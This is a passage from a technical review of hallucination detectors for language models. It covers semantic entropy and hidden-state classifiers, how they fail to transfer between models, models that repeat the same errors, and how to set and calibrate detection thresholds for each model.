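Badu (2026), in *Prediction of Prediction (PoP)*, reports a much smaller drop in performance from transfer than the other hidden-state studies. PoP measures how sharply a hidden state changes direction from each layer to the next, then feeds these measurements and the hidden states to a small trained network. On Llama-3-8B, it reaches an AUROC of 75.5% on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. The drop from transfer is less than 3.5 percentage points according to the text, but the paper's table includes a larger one.

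| Model | Dataset | AUROC | Change from 75.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | FaithDial (dialogue) | 72.1% | −3.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | TruthfulQA | 73.8% | −1.7 |
| Mistral-7B | TruthfulQA | 72.4% | −3.1 |
| Mistral-7B | HaluEval (questions and dialogue) | 71.2% | −4.3 |

The first row changes only the dataset, so it does not test transfer between models. The other three rows may test it, since the table labels them "zero-shot", which suggests that the detector was not trained on the new model. But a detector trained on Llama-3-8B could not accept Qwen2.5-7B's hidden states without a conversion, and the paper describes none. Llama-3-8B has 32 layers and hidden states of 4,096 numbers, while Qwen2.5-7B has 28 layers and states of 3,584, and the size of PoP's trained network depends on both the layer count and the state size. If Badu retrained the network for each model, the results would show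 that the method works on three families, which is a much weaker claim than that a trained detector transfers between them.

The losses are also measured from the wrong baseline, Llama's score on TruthfulQA. The loss from transfer to Mistral should be measured against a detector trained on Mistral's own answers. The TruthfulQA test set is also small, at 15% of 817 questions, or about 123. At that size, the standard error of an AUROC near 75% is roughly four points, which is larger than either of the TruthfulQA differences. These results are too uncertain to outweigh the near-chance transfers in the two larger studies.

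### Token probabilities from a different model

*HALT* is a cleaner test of token probabilities. It runs the same existing, labeled texts through Llama 3.1-8B and Qwen 2.5-7B and records the probabilities each model assigns to the words. Because the texts and labels are the same, a failure to transfer can't come from the two models making different mistakes. The scores below are macro-F1, the average of the F1 for hallucinated texts and the F1 for faithful ones.

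| Source of the probabilities | Detector trained on Llama | Detector trained on Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1-8B | 0.670 | 0.51 |
| Qwen 2.5-7B | 0.540 | 0.627 |

Random guessing in proportion to the two classes would give 0.507, so the Qwen detector is no better than guessing on Llama, and the Llama detector is only slightly better than guessing on Qwen. The paper attributes this to differences in the range of entropy and in how uncertainty rises and falls around an error. A new threshold might be enough to correct for the difference in range, but the detector would have to be retrained to handle a different pattern of rise and fall.

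This detector is fairly easy to retrain. The labelled texts can be reused without grading new answers, and training takes minutes on one graphics processor. *HALT* trained separate detectors for eight models from the SmolLM, Llama and Qwen families, with 360 million to 70 billion parameters, and all scored between 0.59 and 0.67. But in practice, a detector usually has to score text that the model wrote itself. On Llama's own answers to three datasets outside its training, the Llama detector's AUROC was 0.90 for one set of reading questions (SQuAD), 0.65 for another (CoQA) and 0.59 for news summaries.

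Yeh, Kamachee and colleagues (2025), in *HalluEntity*, also used one model's probabilities to check another's writing, but mostly without training a classifier. They took 157 biographies by GPT-3.5 and labelled 18,785 words and short phrases, 15% of which were hallucinated. They computed token probabilities for the biographies with 17 open-weight models from eight families. Plain token probability had an AUROC of only 0.54 to 0.62 across the models, while Focus, the best of the five scores tested, had 0.74 to 0.79. The choice of score affected AUROC far more than the choice of model, and larger models were seldom better.

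Much of this consistency may come from the text itself rather than from successful transfer. Focus gives a score of zero to every word outside a list of keywords, most of which are names, numbers and other nouns. The list is the same whichever model supplies the probabilities, and names contain hallucinations nearly twice as often as other words. A score that only picked out names would therefore beat guessing on all 17 models.

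The comparison did not include GPT-3.5's own probabilities, so it can't show how much accuracy was lost by using another model's. The SelfCheckGPT experiments did include the probabilities of the model that wrote the text, and LLaMA-30B's were clearly worse. The two models' probabilities also measure different things. If Llama assigns a low probability to a birth date, that is some evidence that the date is wrong, but little evidence of whether GPT-3.5 would give the same date again. Semantic entropy could not be included in the comparison because it scores whole answers and not individual words.

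### What untrained detectors avoid

Semantic entropy avoids the failure of the older classifiers because it has no learned weights to transfer between models. Without graded answers, it averaged about 0.70 on CHORD's eight models, where the older trained detectors were at chance. When graded answers are available, it is less accurate than a trained classifier. In Dardini and Calegari's experiments, classifiers trained on the same model they were tested on averaged 0.825, compared with 0.67 for semantic entropy.

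Similar AUROCs on Llama and Qwen don't show that one semantic entropy threshold would suit both, because AUROC measures only how well the scores rank answers. Dardini and Calegari report a case where the ranking stayed similar but the scale of the scores shifted, although they used a trained classifier and changed the dataset within each model. On NQ-Open, a classifier trained on TriviaQA had an AUROC of 0.837, not far below the 0.868 of one trained on NQ-Open. But its calibration error, the typical gap between the predicted chance of being correct and the actual share correct, was 0.138, compared with 0.055 for the classifier trained on NQ-Open.

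Among these studies, only the cross-model scores in *HALT* appear to use a threshold set on another model, and they fell sharply. Yeh and colleagues also report F1, but they use the labels to choose the best threshold for each model. Someone who moves semantic entropy from Llama to Qwen can reasonably expect it to rank answers better than chance, but would have to remeasure its false-alarm rate.

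## Repeated errors and the effect of post-training on answer variety

Semantic entropy is 0 whenever all the samples have the same meaning, so no threshold can catch a repeated error without flagging every answer. Taking more samples helps only if the model sometimes answers differently. Even then, a model that answers G12D 90% of the time gives that answer in all ten samples about 35% of the time (0.9^10).

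Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, measured how much these errors matter. They drew 15 samples at temperature 0.5 for each question from TriviaQA and SciQ, a set of science questions. They called an error repeated if every sample agreed in meaning with the model's most likely answer. They built two test sets, one in which every wrong answer was a repeated error and one in which the wrong answers all varied across samples. The table gives the AUROC of semantic entropy.

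| Model | SciQ, repeated errors | SciQ, varying errors | TriviaQA, repeated errors | TriviaQA, varying errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.46 | 0.88 | 0.52 | 0.92 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.48 | 0.82 | 0.45 | 0.91 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.54 | 0.88 | 0.44 | 0.91 |
| Mistral-12B | 0.36 | 0.82 | 0.45 | 0.91 |

Semantic entropy detects errors that vary between samples about equally well for all three families, especially on TriviaQA. It is mostly worse than guessing when a model repeats the same error, because some correct answers vary between samples and so get higher entropy scores than the repeated errors.

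An AUROC averages over the wrong answers, so these scores show how much repeated errors can lower a model's overall AUROC. With Llama's TriviaQA scores, a model that repeated 20% of its errors would have an AUROC of 0.8 × 0.92 + 0.2 × 0.52, or 0.84. A model that repeated 60% of them would have an AUROC of 0.68, even though the detector would catch confabulations equally well in both models.

Other detectors also do worse on repeated errors but still provide some signal. P(True) scored between 0.53 and 0.75 on them. Classifiers trained on each model's hidden states scored 0.75 to 0.86, compared with 0.86 to 0.96 on varying errors.

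Repeated errors also seem to make up a larger share of all errors in larger models. Tan and colleagues counted repeated and varying errors in nine Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. Larger models made far fewer varying errors, but the number of repeated errors stayed level or rose slightly. This shift would help explain why semantic entropy worked worst on the largest model in the GPT-4.1 series.

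### Base models and assistants

Some of this repetition may come from post-training, which turns a base model that only predicts text into an assistant. In *The Alignment Tax*, Liu (2026) drew ten samples at temperature 1 for each of the first 200 TruthfulQA questions and counted the questions whose samples all fell into one group. Tulu-3 in the table is an assistant built on Llama-3.1-8B.

| Model | Questions with one group | Average number of groups |
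|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, base | 1.0% | 9.26 |
| Qwen3-14B, assistant | 28.5% | 3.58 |
| LLaMA-3.2-3B, assistant | 5.5% | 7.27 |
| Mistral-7B, assistant | 1.0% | 7.87 |
| Tulu-3, assistant | 0.5% | 9.31 |

If these figures are right, semantic entropy can't distinguish right answers from wrong ones on more than a quarter of the questions for Qwen's assistant, but on almost none for Mistral's. Liu attributes the 27.5-point gap between the two Qwen models to post-training because that is the only difference between them.

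Liu compared three published stages of one model to find out which part of post-training reduces answer variety. The answers from the base model, Mistral-7B, formed a single group on 0.0% of the questions. The share rose to 1.5% after fine-tuning on example answers and to 4.0% after direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to favour the better of two answers. Liu concludes that DPO drives the collapse in variety.

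The evidence for that is weak. With 200 questions, 1.5% and 4.0% are only three and eight questions. The average number of groups fell by about 0.6 at each stage, from 9.28 to 8.63 and then to 8.01, so by this measure fine-tuning on examples reduced variety as much as the stage after it. In the Tulu-3 series, fine-tuning on examples lowered the average from 9.46 to 9.02, and the later stages, which included DPO, raised it to 9.31. The large effect in Qwen remains unexplained because Qwen's developers have not published the intermediate stages.

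Liu also argues that DPO suppresses variety between answers while largely preserving the uncertainty in individual tokens, but the reported averages don't show this. Between the base model and the DPO version, average token entropy fell by 34%, from 1.175 to 0.776 nats, while average semantic entropy fell by only 13%. Semantic entropy may understate the loss of variety, because ten samples can form at most ten groups. Token entropy does have the practical advantage that it can still differ between questions when all the samples agree. In Liu's main test, its AUROC was 0.60 on questions whose samples formed a single group, where the AUROC of semantic entropy is exactly 0.5.

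### How the grouping method changes the result

Liu's main result is that for 40% of the 790 questions, all the answers fell into a single group. That percentage depends heavily on how one decides whether two answers mean the same thing.

| Grouping method | Questions | Share with one group |
|---|---|---|
| Shared pairs of characters | All 790 | 40% |
| Similarity of embeddings | All 790 | 79% |
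| Shared pairs of characters | First 200 | 28.5% |
| Entailment, three models | First 200 | 6% to 9% |

The first method, which also produced the comparison between families, merges two answers if they share at least 40% of their distinct pairs of neighbouring characters. It would merge contradictory answers such as "Sotorasib targets KRAS G12C" and "Sotorasib targets KRAS G12D", which share 22 of 24 pairs. Whether embeddings (lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning) separate such answers depends on the cut-off.

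Entailment, the method semantic entropy normally uses, gives the lowest share. Liu considers this an underestimate because the entailment models often put paraphrases in separate groups. That is plausible, but the low share also means that a standard semantic entropy detector would give a score of exactly 0 on far fewer questions than the headline figure suggests. Its AUROC on these 200 questions was still only about 0.51, so most of its failure must come from questions where the samples formed several groups.

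The comparison between families is even less reliable. Mistral-7B's answers formed a single group on 1.0% of questions when grouped by character pairs, but on 78% of a 50-question subset when grouped by embeddings. In a separate check of 30 questions, Liu grouped by character pairs with a stricter cut-off of 60% and found a single group on 63% of them. This is hard to reconcile with the 1.0% figure, because a stricter cut-off can only split groups. The main experiment has a similar problem. The reported share of single-group questions should fall as the cut-off rises from 30% to 50%, but it increases from 28% to 55%. Until someone regroups the same samples with one method, these data can't establish whether Qwen repeats itself more than Mistral.

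Answer length also affects how often a model's answers to a question all fall into a single group. On 50 questions, this share fell from 32% to 10% for Qwen3-14B when Liu raised the answer limit from 40 tokens to 100, and to 8% at 200 tokens. Longer answers contain more incidental detail, so they overlap less even when the main point is the same.

The direction of the gap between Qwen's base model and its assistant is probably real, since Liu treated both models the same way, but its size is less certain. Assistants tend to answer in a set format, while base models can drift into other text, and a method based on shared characters will count that drift as variety. Grouping the base model's answers by entailment would help separate differences in style from differences in content. Liu also did not filter out abstentions, which can form a single group. All the models had between 3 and 14 billion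 parameters and ran at 4-bit precision.

Other research broadly supports the idea that post-training makes models repeat errors. Liu cites Zhang and colleagues' *Verbalized Sampling* (2025), in which a measure of output diversity fell from 20.8% to 10.8% after DPO, though this concerns variety in general, not repeated factual errors. Tan and colleagues provide independent evidence that assistants from several families repeat errors, but they tested no base models, so they can't tell whether post-training is the cause.

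For reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, the evidence is indirect. Liu reports that Chen and colleagues (2025) found that reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, a common way to train such models, increases the entropy of individual tokens but reduces the variety of final answers. Tulu-3 also went through a stage of this training, yet it had the lowest share of single groups in Liu's comparison. Qwen3 models can reason before answering, but Liu turned reasoning off in the test of answer length.

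### Misconceptions in TruthfulQA

TruthfulQA is an especially hard test for sampling-based detectors because it focuses on common misconceptions, and a model that has learned a false belief may state it as consistently as a fact. *The Confidence Manifold* (Cho, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared semantic entropy on this dataset with linear classifiers trained on each model's hidden states.

| Model | Semantic entropy | P(True) | Trained classifier |
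|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.56 | 0.44 | 0.80 |
| GPT-2-Medium | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.84 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.92 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.58 | 0.64 | 0.94 |

Semantic entropy did about as badly on the two GPT-2 models, which had no post-training, as on the two assistants. The failure therefore does not require post-training, although GPT-2 is so small that its errors may have other causes.

The contrast with ordinary questions is clearer for P(True). On Qwen2-7B, P(True) reached 0.93 to 0.95 on three other datasets, about as high as a simple classifier based on hidden states. Cho and colleagues conclude that reading a model's internals has an advantage only for misconceptions, where its output reflects a confident false belief.

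The classifiers' lead is probably smaller in practice than the table suggests. Cho and colleagues trained them to distinguish correct from incorrect answers supplied with the dataset. Semantic entropy has one value per question, so it can't separate a right answer from a wrong answer to the same question. A fairer test would grade answers that the models wrote themselves. The classifiers also failed to transfer between GPT-2 and Qwen2-7B, with AUROCs of 0.44 to 0.48, which agrees with the failures described in the previous section.

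### False claims that follow other false claims

In a long answer, a model may invent one fact and then make more false claims that build on it. Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, argues that semantic entropy is "blind" to these later claims and that the problem grows with model size. Four Qwen3 models, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, wrote long answers to open-ended factual prompts, and a Claude model with web search checked each claim. Chakrabarti compared the first false claim in a run with the false claims that came directly after it.

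| Model | Entropy of the first false claim | Entropy of later false claims | Number of first claims | Number of later claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.365 | 0.264 | 763 | 4,588 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.296 | 0.204 | 737 | 2,754 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.306 | 0.203 | 708 | 2,110 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.255 | 0.167 | 650 | 1,448 |

Entropy is 28% to 34% lower on the later claims, so a threshold that catches the first invention could well miss those that follow. But the absolute difference stays at about 0.09 to 0.10 nats across model sizes. There are six times as many later claims as first ones in the smallest model, but only about twice as many in the largest. Chakrabarti's evidence that larger models are more prone to chains of errors comes from a different measure, which compares how likely a claim is to be false after a false claim and after a true one. A claim was 1.08 times as likely to be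 false after a false claim in the smallest model, and 1.71 times as likely in the 8-billion-parameter model.

"Blindness" is too strong for this result, because the test compares false claims only with other false claims. A detector has to separate false claims from true ones, and if true claims had an entropy of 0.05, it could still catch many of the later inventions. The comparison gives no detection rate, false-alarm rate or AUROC.

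Low entropy in this test also doesn't necessarily mean that the model repeats the error. Chakrabarti drew 25 other answers to the same prompt and sorted them by whether they supported the claim, contradicted it or did neither. If a model invents the university where a scientist studied, and then the title of a thesis written there, most of the other answers will not mention a thesis. Those answers all fall into the "neither" group, so the entropy is near 0 even though the title is arbitrary. SelfCheckGPT would count the same answers as evidence against the title, because they don't support it. The later false claims may therefore be confabulations that this version of semantic entropy scores too low. Chakrabarti ran the models with reasoning switched off, so the result may not apply when they reason first.

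### Comparing answers from different families

If a model always makes the same mistake, a model from another company may not. Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026), in *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, use this idea to compute an uncertainty score from text alone. They measure how similar two answers are in meaning, on a scale where 1 means identical. A model's disagreement with itself is 1 minus the average similarity between its own samples. To this they add a second term, which is the average similarity between the model's own samples minus the average similarity between its answers and other models' answers. The model's similarity to itself cancels out, so the total is 1 minus the average similarity between its answers and the other models' answers.

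The sotorasib example shows when this helps. Suppose each of five models gives the same answer every time, and similarity is 1 for matching answers and 0 otherwise.

| Model under test | Four other models | Semantic entropy | Disagreement with the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| G12D (wrong) | Three say G12C, one says G12D | 0 | 0.75 |
| G12C (right) | Three say G12C, one says G12D | 0 | 0.25 |
| G12D (wrong) | All say G12D | 0 | 0 |
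| G12C (right) | All say G12D | 0 | 1 |

In the first two cases, the new score distinguishes a wrong answer from a right one, which semantic entropy can't do. In the third, all five models give the same wrong answer, so the error appears completely safe. In the fourth, the method flags the only model that answers correctly.

Hamidieh and colleagues tested the method on five assistants with 7 to 9 billion parameters, from the Gemma, Granite, Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. They kept the total at ten samples by drawing two from each of the five models instead of ten from one. The average AUROC rose on all ten datasets, with the largest gain, 0.15, on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts. Among the 5% of answers that were most consistent across a model's own samples, disagreement with the other models was significantly higher for wrong answers than for right ones.

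They also tested two commercial models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The AUROC rose from 0.59 to 0.70 for GPT-4o and from 0.53 to 0.58 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The lower figures use the model's disagreement with itself, so this sampling-based score was weak on both families and close to guessing on Claude.

The method works best when the models tend to get the same questions right. When they get different questions right, a correct answer often differs from the others, as in the fourth case. On TruthfulQA, gains were small, and accuracy after withholding the most uncertain fifth of answers was lower with the new score (73.0%) than with self-disagreement alone (75.0%). Hamidieh and colleagues attribute the small gains to questions with several valid answers, but shared misconceptions would have a similar effect. They acknowledge that the score underestimates uncertainty when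 models share training data or biases.

Tan and colleagues instead have a second model read the question and the finished answer, and they train a classifier on its hidden states to predict whether the answer is wrong. This takes one pass through the second model and no extra samples. On repeated errors by Qwen2.5-7B in SciQ, a classifier trained on that model's own hidden states had an AUROC of 0.825. Combining it with a classifier trained on Llama-3.1-70B's hidden states raised the AUROC to 0.879, compared with 0.869 when the second model was the similarly sized Qwen2.5-72B. The Llama classifier alone reached 0.874, so the approach could work for a closed model whose hidden states are unavailable, provided that someone grades enough of its answers for training.

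How well either method can work depends on how often model families make the same mistake. Llama-3.1-70B consistently gave the same wrong answer on only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B made a repeated error. That is encouraging, but Llama-3.1-70B is a much larger model, and errors it made only occasionally did not count as shared. The questions were also ordinary science and trivia. Families trained on the same web text may share many more of the misconceptions that TruthfulQA targets, and comparing their answers would not reveal those errors.

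## Setting a threshold for each model

A hallucination detector flags answers that score above a chosen threshold. Equal AUROCs don't justify choosing that threshold on one model with plenty of graded answers and reusing it for every other model, even though this would take the least work. The earlier five-question example showed this, and a larger idealised example shows how much the false-alarm and detection rates can change when the threshold is reused.

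Suppose right answers and wrong answers each have normally distributed scores with a standard deviation of 0.4. (Real entropy scores can't be negative and often cluster at 0, which causes separate problems described below.) On model A, right answers average 0.3 and wrong answers average 1.0. Model B's answers vary more, so its averages are higher, at 0.8 and 1.5. In both models, wrong answers score 0.7 higher on average. The difference between a random wrong answer's score and a random right answer's score has a standard deviation of 0.4 × √2, or 0.57, so it is positive 89% of the time. Both models therefore have an AUROC of 0.89.

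The threshold that flags 5% of A's right answers is 0.3 + 1.645 × 0.4, or 0.96. The equivalent threshold for B is 1.46.

| Threshold | Used on | False-alarm rate | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.96, set on A | A | 5% | 54% |
| 0.96, set on A | B | 35% | 91% |
| 1.46, set on B | B | 5% | 54% |
| 1.46, set on B | A | 0.2% | 13% |

Using model A's threshold on model B flags about a third of B's correct answers, which users would soon notice. Using B's threshold on A is more dangerous because the detector misses 87% of A's errors, and users could easily take the lack of warnings as a sign that A is accurate.

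The shift of 0.5 between the two models is invented. Liu's comparison of assistants used a rough grouping method, but it suggests that a shift of this size is plausible.

### How often the model is wrong

A detector's warnings are also worth less on a model that errs less often, even if its detection rate d and false-alarm rate f stay the same. For a model that errs on a share π of questions, Bayes' rule gives the precision, which is the share of flagged answers that are actually wrong:

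precision = πd / (πd + (1 − π)f).

The table applies this to the example.

| Model's error rate | Precision with its own threshold (d = 54%, f = 5%) | Precision with A's threshold on B (d = 91%, f = 35%) |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 88% | 64% |
| 20% | 73% | 40% |
| 10% | 55% | 23% |
| 5% | 36% | 12% |

With a threshold set for it, a model that errs 40% of the time gets warnings that are correct 88% of the time. If its error rate falls to 5% and the threshold stays the same, almost two in three warnings are false. Raising the threshold can restore the 88% precision, but the detector then catches far fewer errors. For a version of model A that errs 5% of the time, the threshold would have to rise from 0.96 to about 1.64, and the detector would catch only about 5% of the errors.

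The choice of threshold therefore depends on which quantity a user wants to hold constant across models. A service that withholds flagged answers may care most about the false-alarm rate, because each false alarm withholds a correct answer. A team that checks flagged answers by hand may care more about precision. To hold precision constant, it would need different thresholds for models with different error rates, even if their score distributions were identical.

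### Thresholds moved between kinds of question

*HalluScan* (Cherif, 2026) moved thresholds between kinds of question, and its results show how strongly error rates can affect such transfers. It tested six detection methods on four small models with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters (two from the Qwen2.5 series, one SmolLM2 and one StableLM2). Each model answered 50 questions from each of three sources: ARC-Challenge (multiple-choice school science), Natural Questions (real Google queries) and TruthfulQA. Cherif chose the thresholds that gave the best F1 on one source, then applied them to all three.

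The table gives the F1 averaged over the six methods. The last row gives the F1 from flagging every answer, which depends only on the error rates.

| Threshold tuned on | ARC-Challenge (2.5% wrong) | Natural Questions (74% wrong) | TruthfulQA (93% wrong) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.19 | 0.41 | 0.39 |
| Natural Questions | 0.06 | 0.82 | 0.85 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.06 | 0.82 | 0.85 |
| *None: flag every answer* | 0.05 | 0.85 | 0.96 |

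Cherif concludes that no universal threshold can work across a 37-fold difference in error rates and that each domain needs its own. The conclusion is sensible, but these figures are weak evidence for it. Thresholds seem to transfer well between Natural Questions and TruthfulQA, yet flagging every answer would have scored higher on both. It would even have beaten the thresholds tuned on those same questions, which is odd, because a search for the best F1 could have selected a threshold that flags every answer. The ARC-Challenge column is based on only five wrong answers, all from SmolLM2.

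F1 is a poor measure of threshold transfer because it changes with the share of wrong answers even if the detection and false-alarm rates stay the same. Reporting those two rates separately would show whether the scores had shifted or only the share of wrong answers. More generally, *Mycelium* (Belikova and Rykov, 2026) treats a detector's reported score as a property of both the detector and the benchmark, with the thresholding step as part of what the benchmark measures.

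*HalluScan* also gives a reason to check each model separately before setting a threshold. Across all 600 answers, semantic entropy was slightly higher for right answers than for wrong ones, so Cherif reversed the scores for every model. Qwen2.5-3B then had an AUROC of 0.31 on TruthfulQA and 0.39 on Natural Questions. Before the reversal, its AUROCs must have been 0.69 and 0.61, so its entropy tended to be higher for wrong answers. The TruthfulQA figure is very uncertain because the four models together gave only 14 right answers there. Still, reversing the scores based on pooled data appears to have made the detector worse than guessing for this model.

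### Computing a threshold from graded answers

Setting a false-alarm rate for a new model requires a sample of its correct answers. If a threshold flags 5% of 200 correct answers, the 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.05 × 0.95 / 200), or about 3 percentage points. The margin would be 6 points with 50 correct answers and 1.4 points with 1,000.

Conformal prediction, a standard statistical method, turns such a sample into a threshold with a guarantee:

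1. Collect n correct answers from the model and compute their detector scores.
2. Sort the scores from lowest to highest.
3. For a target false-alarm rate α, take the score at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. Flag any new answer that scores higher.

With 200 correct answers and a target of 5%, the position is 201 × 0.95, which rounds up to 191. The detector then flags any answer that scores above the tenth-highest in the sample. A new correct answer from the same source is equally likely to land in any of the 201 possible positions relative to the sample, and only the top ten are flagged, so its chance of being flagged is at most 10/201, just under 5%. This holds whatever the shape of the distribution, so it applies to entropy scores as well as to normally distributed ones.

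The guarantee holds only on average over all possible samples of 200, and the threshold from any one sample will usually have a true false-alarm rate between about 2% and 8%. It also averages over kinds of question, so a detector could flag 2% of correct trivia answers and 15% of correct medical ones. Most importantly, it requires new answers to come from the same source as the sample, so it no longer holds if the model or the mix of questions changes.

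The method also does not guarantee how many errors the detector will catch. Measuring that requires wrong answers, which are scarce when a model is accurate. If a model errs 40% of the time, 333 graded answers yield 200 correct ones and 133 wrong ones, enough to estimate a detection rate of 54% to within about 8 points. If a model errs 5% of the time, collecting 200 correct answers yields only about ten wrong ones, and the margin grows to about 30 points. Narrowing it to 10 points would require about 100 wrong answers, and so about 2,000 graded ones. For accurate models, controlling false alarms therefore takes far fewer graded answers than finding out whether the detector is useful.

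### Ties between scores

Discrete semantic entropy adds a further difficulty, because ten samples can give only 40 distinct scores. (Ten samples can be split into groups by meaning in 42 ways, but two pairs of these splits have equal entropy.) No score falls between 0, when all the samples agree, and 0.33, when one of the ten differs. With five samples there are only seven possible scores, and the lowest above 0 is 0.50.

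Suppose that 85% of a model's correct answers score 0, 12% score 0.33 and 3% score higher. A threshold just below 0.33 flags 15% of the correct answers and one just above it flags 3%, so no threshold flags exactly 5%. The conformal rule would use the higher threshold, which keeps the rate under the 5% limit but catches fewer errors than a 5% rate would allow. The detector could reach 5% by also flagging a random sixth of the answers that score 0.33, but it would then treat answers with identical scores differently.

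Ties at 0 limit the detection rate as well. If 40% of the model's wrong answers also score 0, the detector can catch at most 60% of errors unless it flags everything. Someone who needs to catch 80% can't do it with this score on this model, however many graded answers they collect. Another model that repeats fewer of its errors might reach 80% easily. A second score, such as token entropy, could separate some of the tied answers.

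### Rescaling the scores instead

One could adjust the scores so that a single threshold suits every model, instead of setting a threshold for each. Villani and colleagues designed their calibrated entropy score partly for this purpose. It needs only one answer and its token probabilities.

The method starts by collecting a model's correct answers and pooling the entropies of all their tokens into a reference distribution. For any entropy value z, F(z) is the share of reference tokens with an entropy of z or less. To score a new answer, the method takes the average entropy of its tokens and the highest entropy of any one token, looks up both values in the reference distribution, and combines the results:

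score = √(F(average) × F(highest)).

For example, if an answer's average token entropy exceeds that of 80% of reference tokens and its highest token entropy exceeds that of 98%, the score is √(0.80 × 0.98), or 0.89. The lookup converts raw entropy to a percentile because typical entropy differs between models.

Villani and colleagues' score would need new reference data for each new model, although they describe it as comparable across models and tasks "without threshold recalibration". The reference distribution comes from the same model and dataset as the answers being scored, and in each of their 80 experiments they built it from the same 500 answers that they then scored. The method therefore moves the calibration work to an earlier step instead of removing it.

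This could still save a lot of effort, because the reference data may not need grades. An unsupervised version, which pools the tokens of all the model's answers, right or wrong, had the same median AUROC as the graded version, 0.653. According to the paper, this is because right and wrong answers have similar token entropies. In the median experiment, the two distributions differ by at most 10 percentage points at any value, so a reference in which half the answers are wrong would be off by only about 5 points.

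However, the experiments report AUROC, so they don't test whether one threshold works on several models. The rescaled score's median AUROC is barely higher than that of average token entropy alone (0.653 against 0.652), so the main reason to prefer it is its comparability across models, which remains untested. To choose a threshold in practice, the paper's appendix recommends ordinary calibration on a separate set of graded test answers, selecting the threshold with the highest detection rate within a false-alarm limit.

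The rescaling may work only in part. If model B's token entropies were twice model A's, the percentiles would cancel the difference and one threshold would suit both. Differences in answer length wouldn't cancel, because a longer answer has more chances to contain one very uncertain token. If token entropies were independent, as the paper's theory assumes, the highest entropy in a typical correct answer would be at the 87th percentile for five tokens, the 95th for 15 and the 99th for 50. A wordier model would therefore tend to have a higher F(highest) on its correct answers. The average would shift too, since it varies less in longer answers.

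The paper's mathematical guarantees are also loose at realistic sample sizes. Under the worst-case formula, ln(2/0.05) / (2 × 0.05²), it takes 738 correct answers to be 95% sure that the reference distribution is within 5 percentage points of the true one everywhere. Fewer are enough if the answers are long, because every token counts as an observation. Even with that accuracy, the general bound allows the final score to be off by √(2 × 0.05), or 0.32, on a scale from 0 to 1.

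The percentile idea works with other detectors too. One could compare each semantic entropy score with the same model's recent scores and flag the top 10%, without grading any answers. In the example with models A and B, this would remove the shift of 0.5 entirely if both had the same error rate. If their error rates differed, the rule would still flag a tenth of each model's answers, which is too few for the weaker model. It would catch 62% of the errors of a model that errs 5% of the time but only 24% of the errors of one that errs 40% of the time.

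### The cost of grading and sampling

If a model answers 80% of questions correctly, about 250 answers must be graded to get 200 correct ones. Generating ten more samples for each question brings the total to 2,750 answers. The detector would use at least that many on its first 250 questions, so generation is a minor part of the work of setting the threshold.

Grading the answers is harder. Most of the studies described so far use a language model to compare each answer with a known correct one, and Villani and colleagues had theirs grade 20 answers per request. Users' questions, unlike benchmark questions, usually don't come with correct answers, so a company can either calibrate on benchmark questions, which differ from what its users ask, or pay experts to grade answers to real questions.

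Grading mistakes also affect thresholds more than AUROC. When Villani and colleagues flipped half of the labels used to build their reference distribution, the median AUROC changed by only 0.0001. But suppose that 10% of the answers a judge marks correct for model A are actually wrong. Those wrong answers have high scores, so they raise the 5% threshold from 0.96 to about 1.15. The true false-alarm rate falls to 1.7%, and the detection rate drops from 54% to 35%. If a judge accepts more wrong answers when they are written in one model family's style, that alone could give two equally uncertain models different thresholds.

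Even after the threshold is set, the detector must draw ten samples for every question. Ciosek, Felicioni and Ghiassian (2025), in *Hallucination Detection on a Budget*, call this prohibitive in many practical cases and estimate semantic entropy from fewer samples. Their method starts with a range of plausible ways the model's probability could be divided among possible meanings, and narrows that range after each sample. It also uses the probability of each sampled answer as a lower limit on the probability of that answer's meaning. If the first sample is "Paris" and the model gave that exact answer a probability of 0.95, the entropy must be low, and further samples would add little. The method keeps sampling only while its estimate is too uncertain, so harder questions get more samples.

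Ciosek and colleagues report that this matches the AUROC of earlier estimates using 59% as many samples. They tested Llama-2-7B, Llama-3.2-3B and Mistral-Small-24B on four datasets. With two samples per question, their estimate had an average AUROC of 0.75, against 0.68 for the discrete version. With five samples the gap narrowed to 0.78 against 0.76. Their estimate does better with two samples because the discrete version then has only two possible scores, one for agreement and one for disagreement, and so only one useful threshold. The new estimate should also reduce ties at 0, since two questions whose samples all agree can still differ in the probabilities of those samples.

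These savings require extra set-up for each model. The method needs a prior estimate of how many different meanings a question's answers tend to have, which Ciosek and colleagues learned from 200 training questions for each combination of model and dataset. It also needs answer probabilities, which some companies withhold. Because the score depends partly on the prior, a threshold chosen for one model's prior may not suit another's.

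### Model updates and fixed settings

A threshold set on one version of a model may not suit the next. Cherif notes that patterns of hallucination change as developers update or fine-tune models and as users change the system prompt. Some companies offer dated versions that are meant to stay fixed, such as the April 2025 release of GPT-4.1 that Villani and colleagues tested. With a general name that always points to the newest version, the model can change without notice.

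Tracking the share of answers flagged is an easy way to notice some of these changes. Suppose models A and B both err 10% of the time. If B replaced A but A's threshold stayed in place, the share of flagged answers would jump from 10% to 40%. If A replaced B but B's threshold stayed, the share would fall from 10% to about 1%. A sudden drop deserves as much attention as a sudden rise, because it could mean either that the threshold doesn't suit the new model or that the new model makes fewer mistakes, and only graded answers can distinguish the two.

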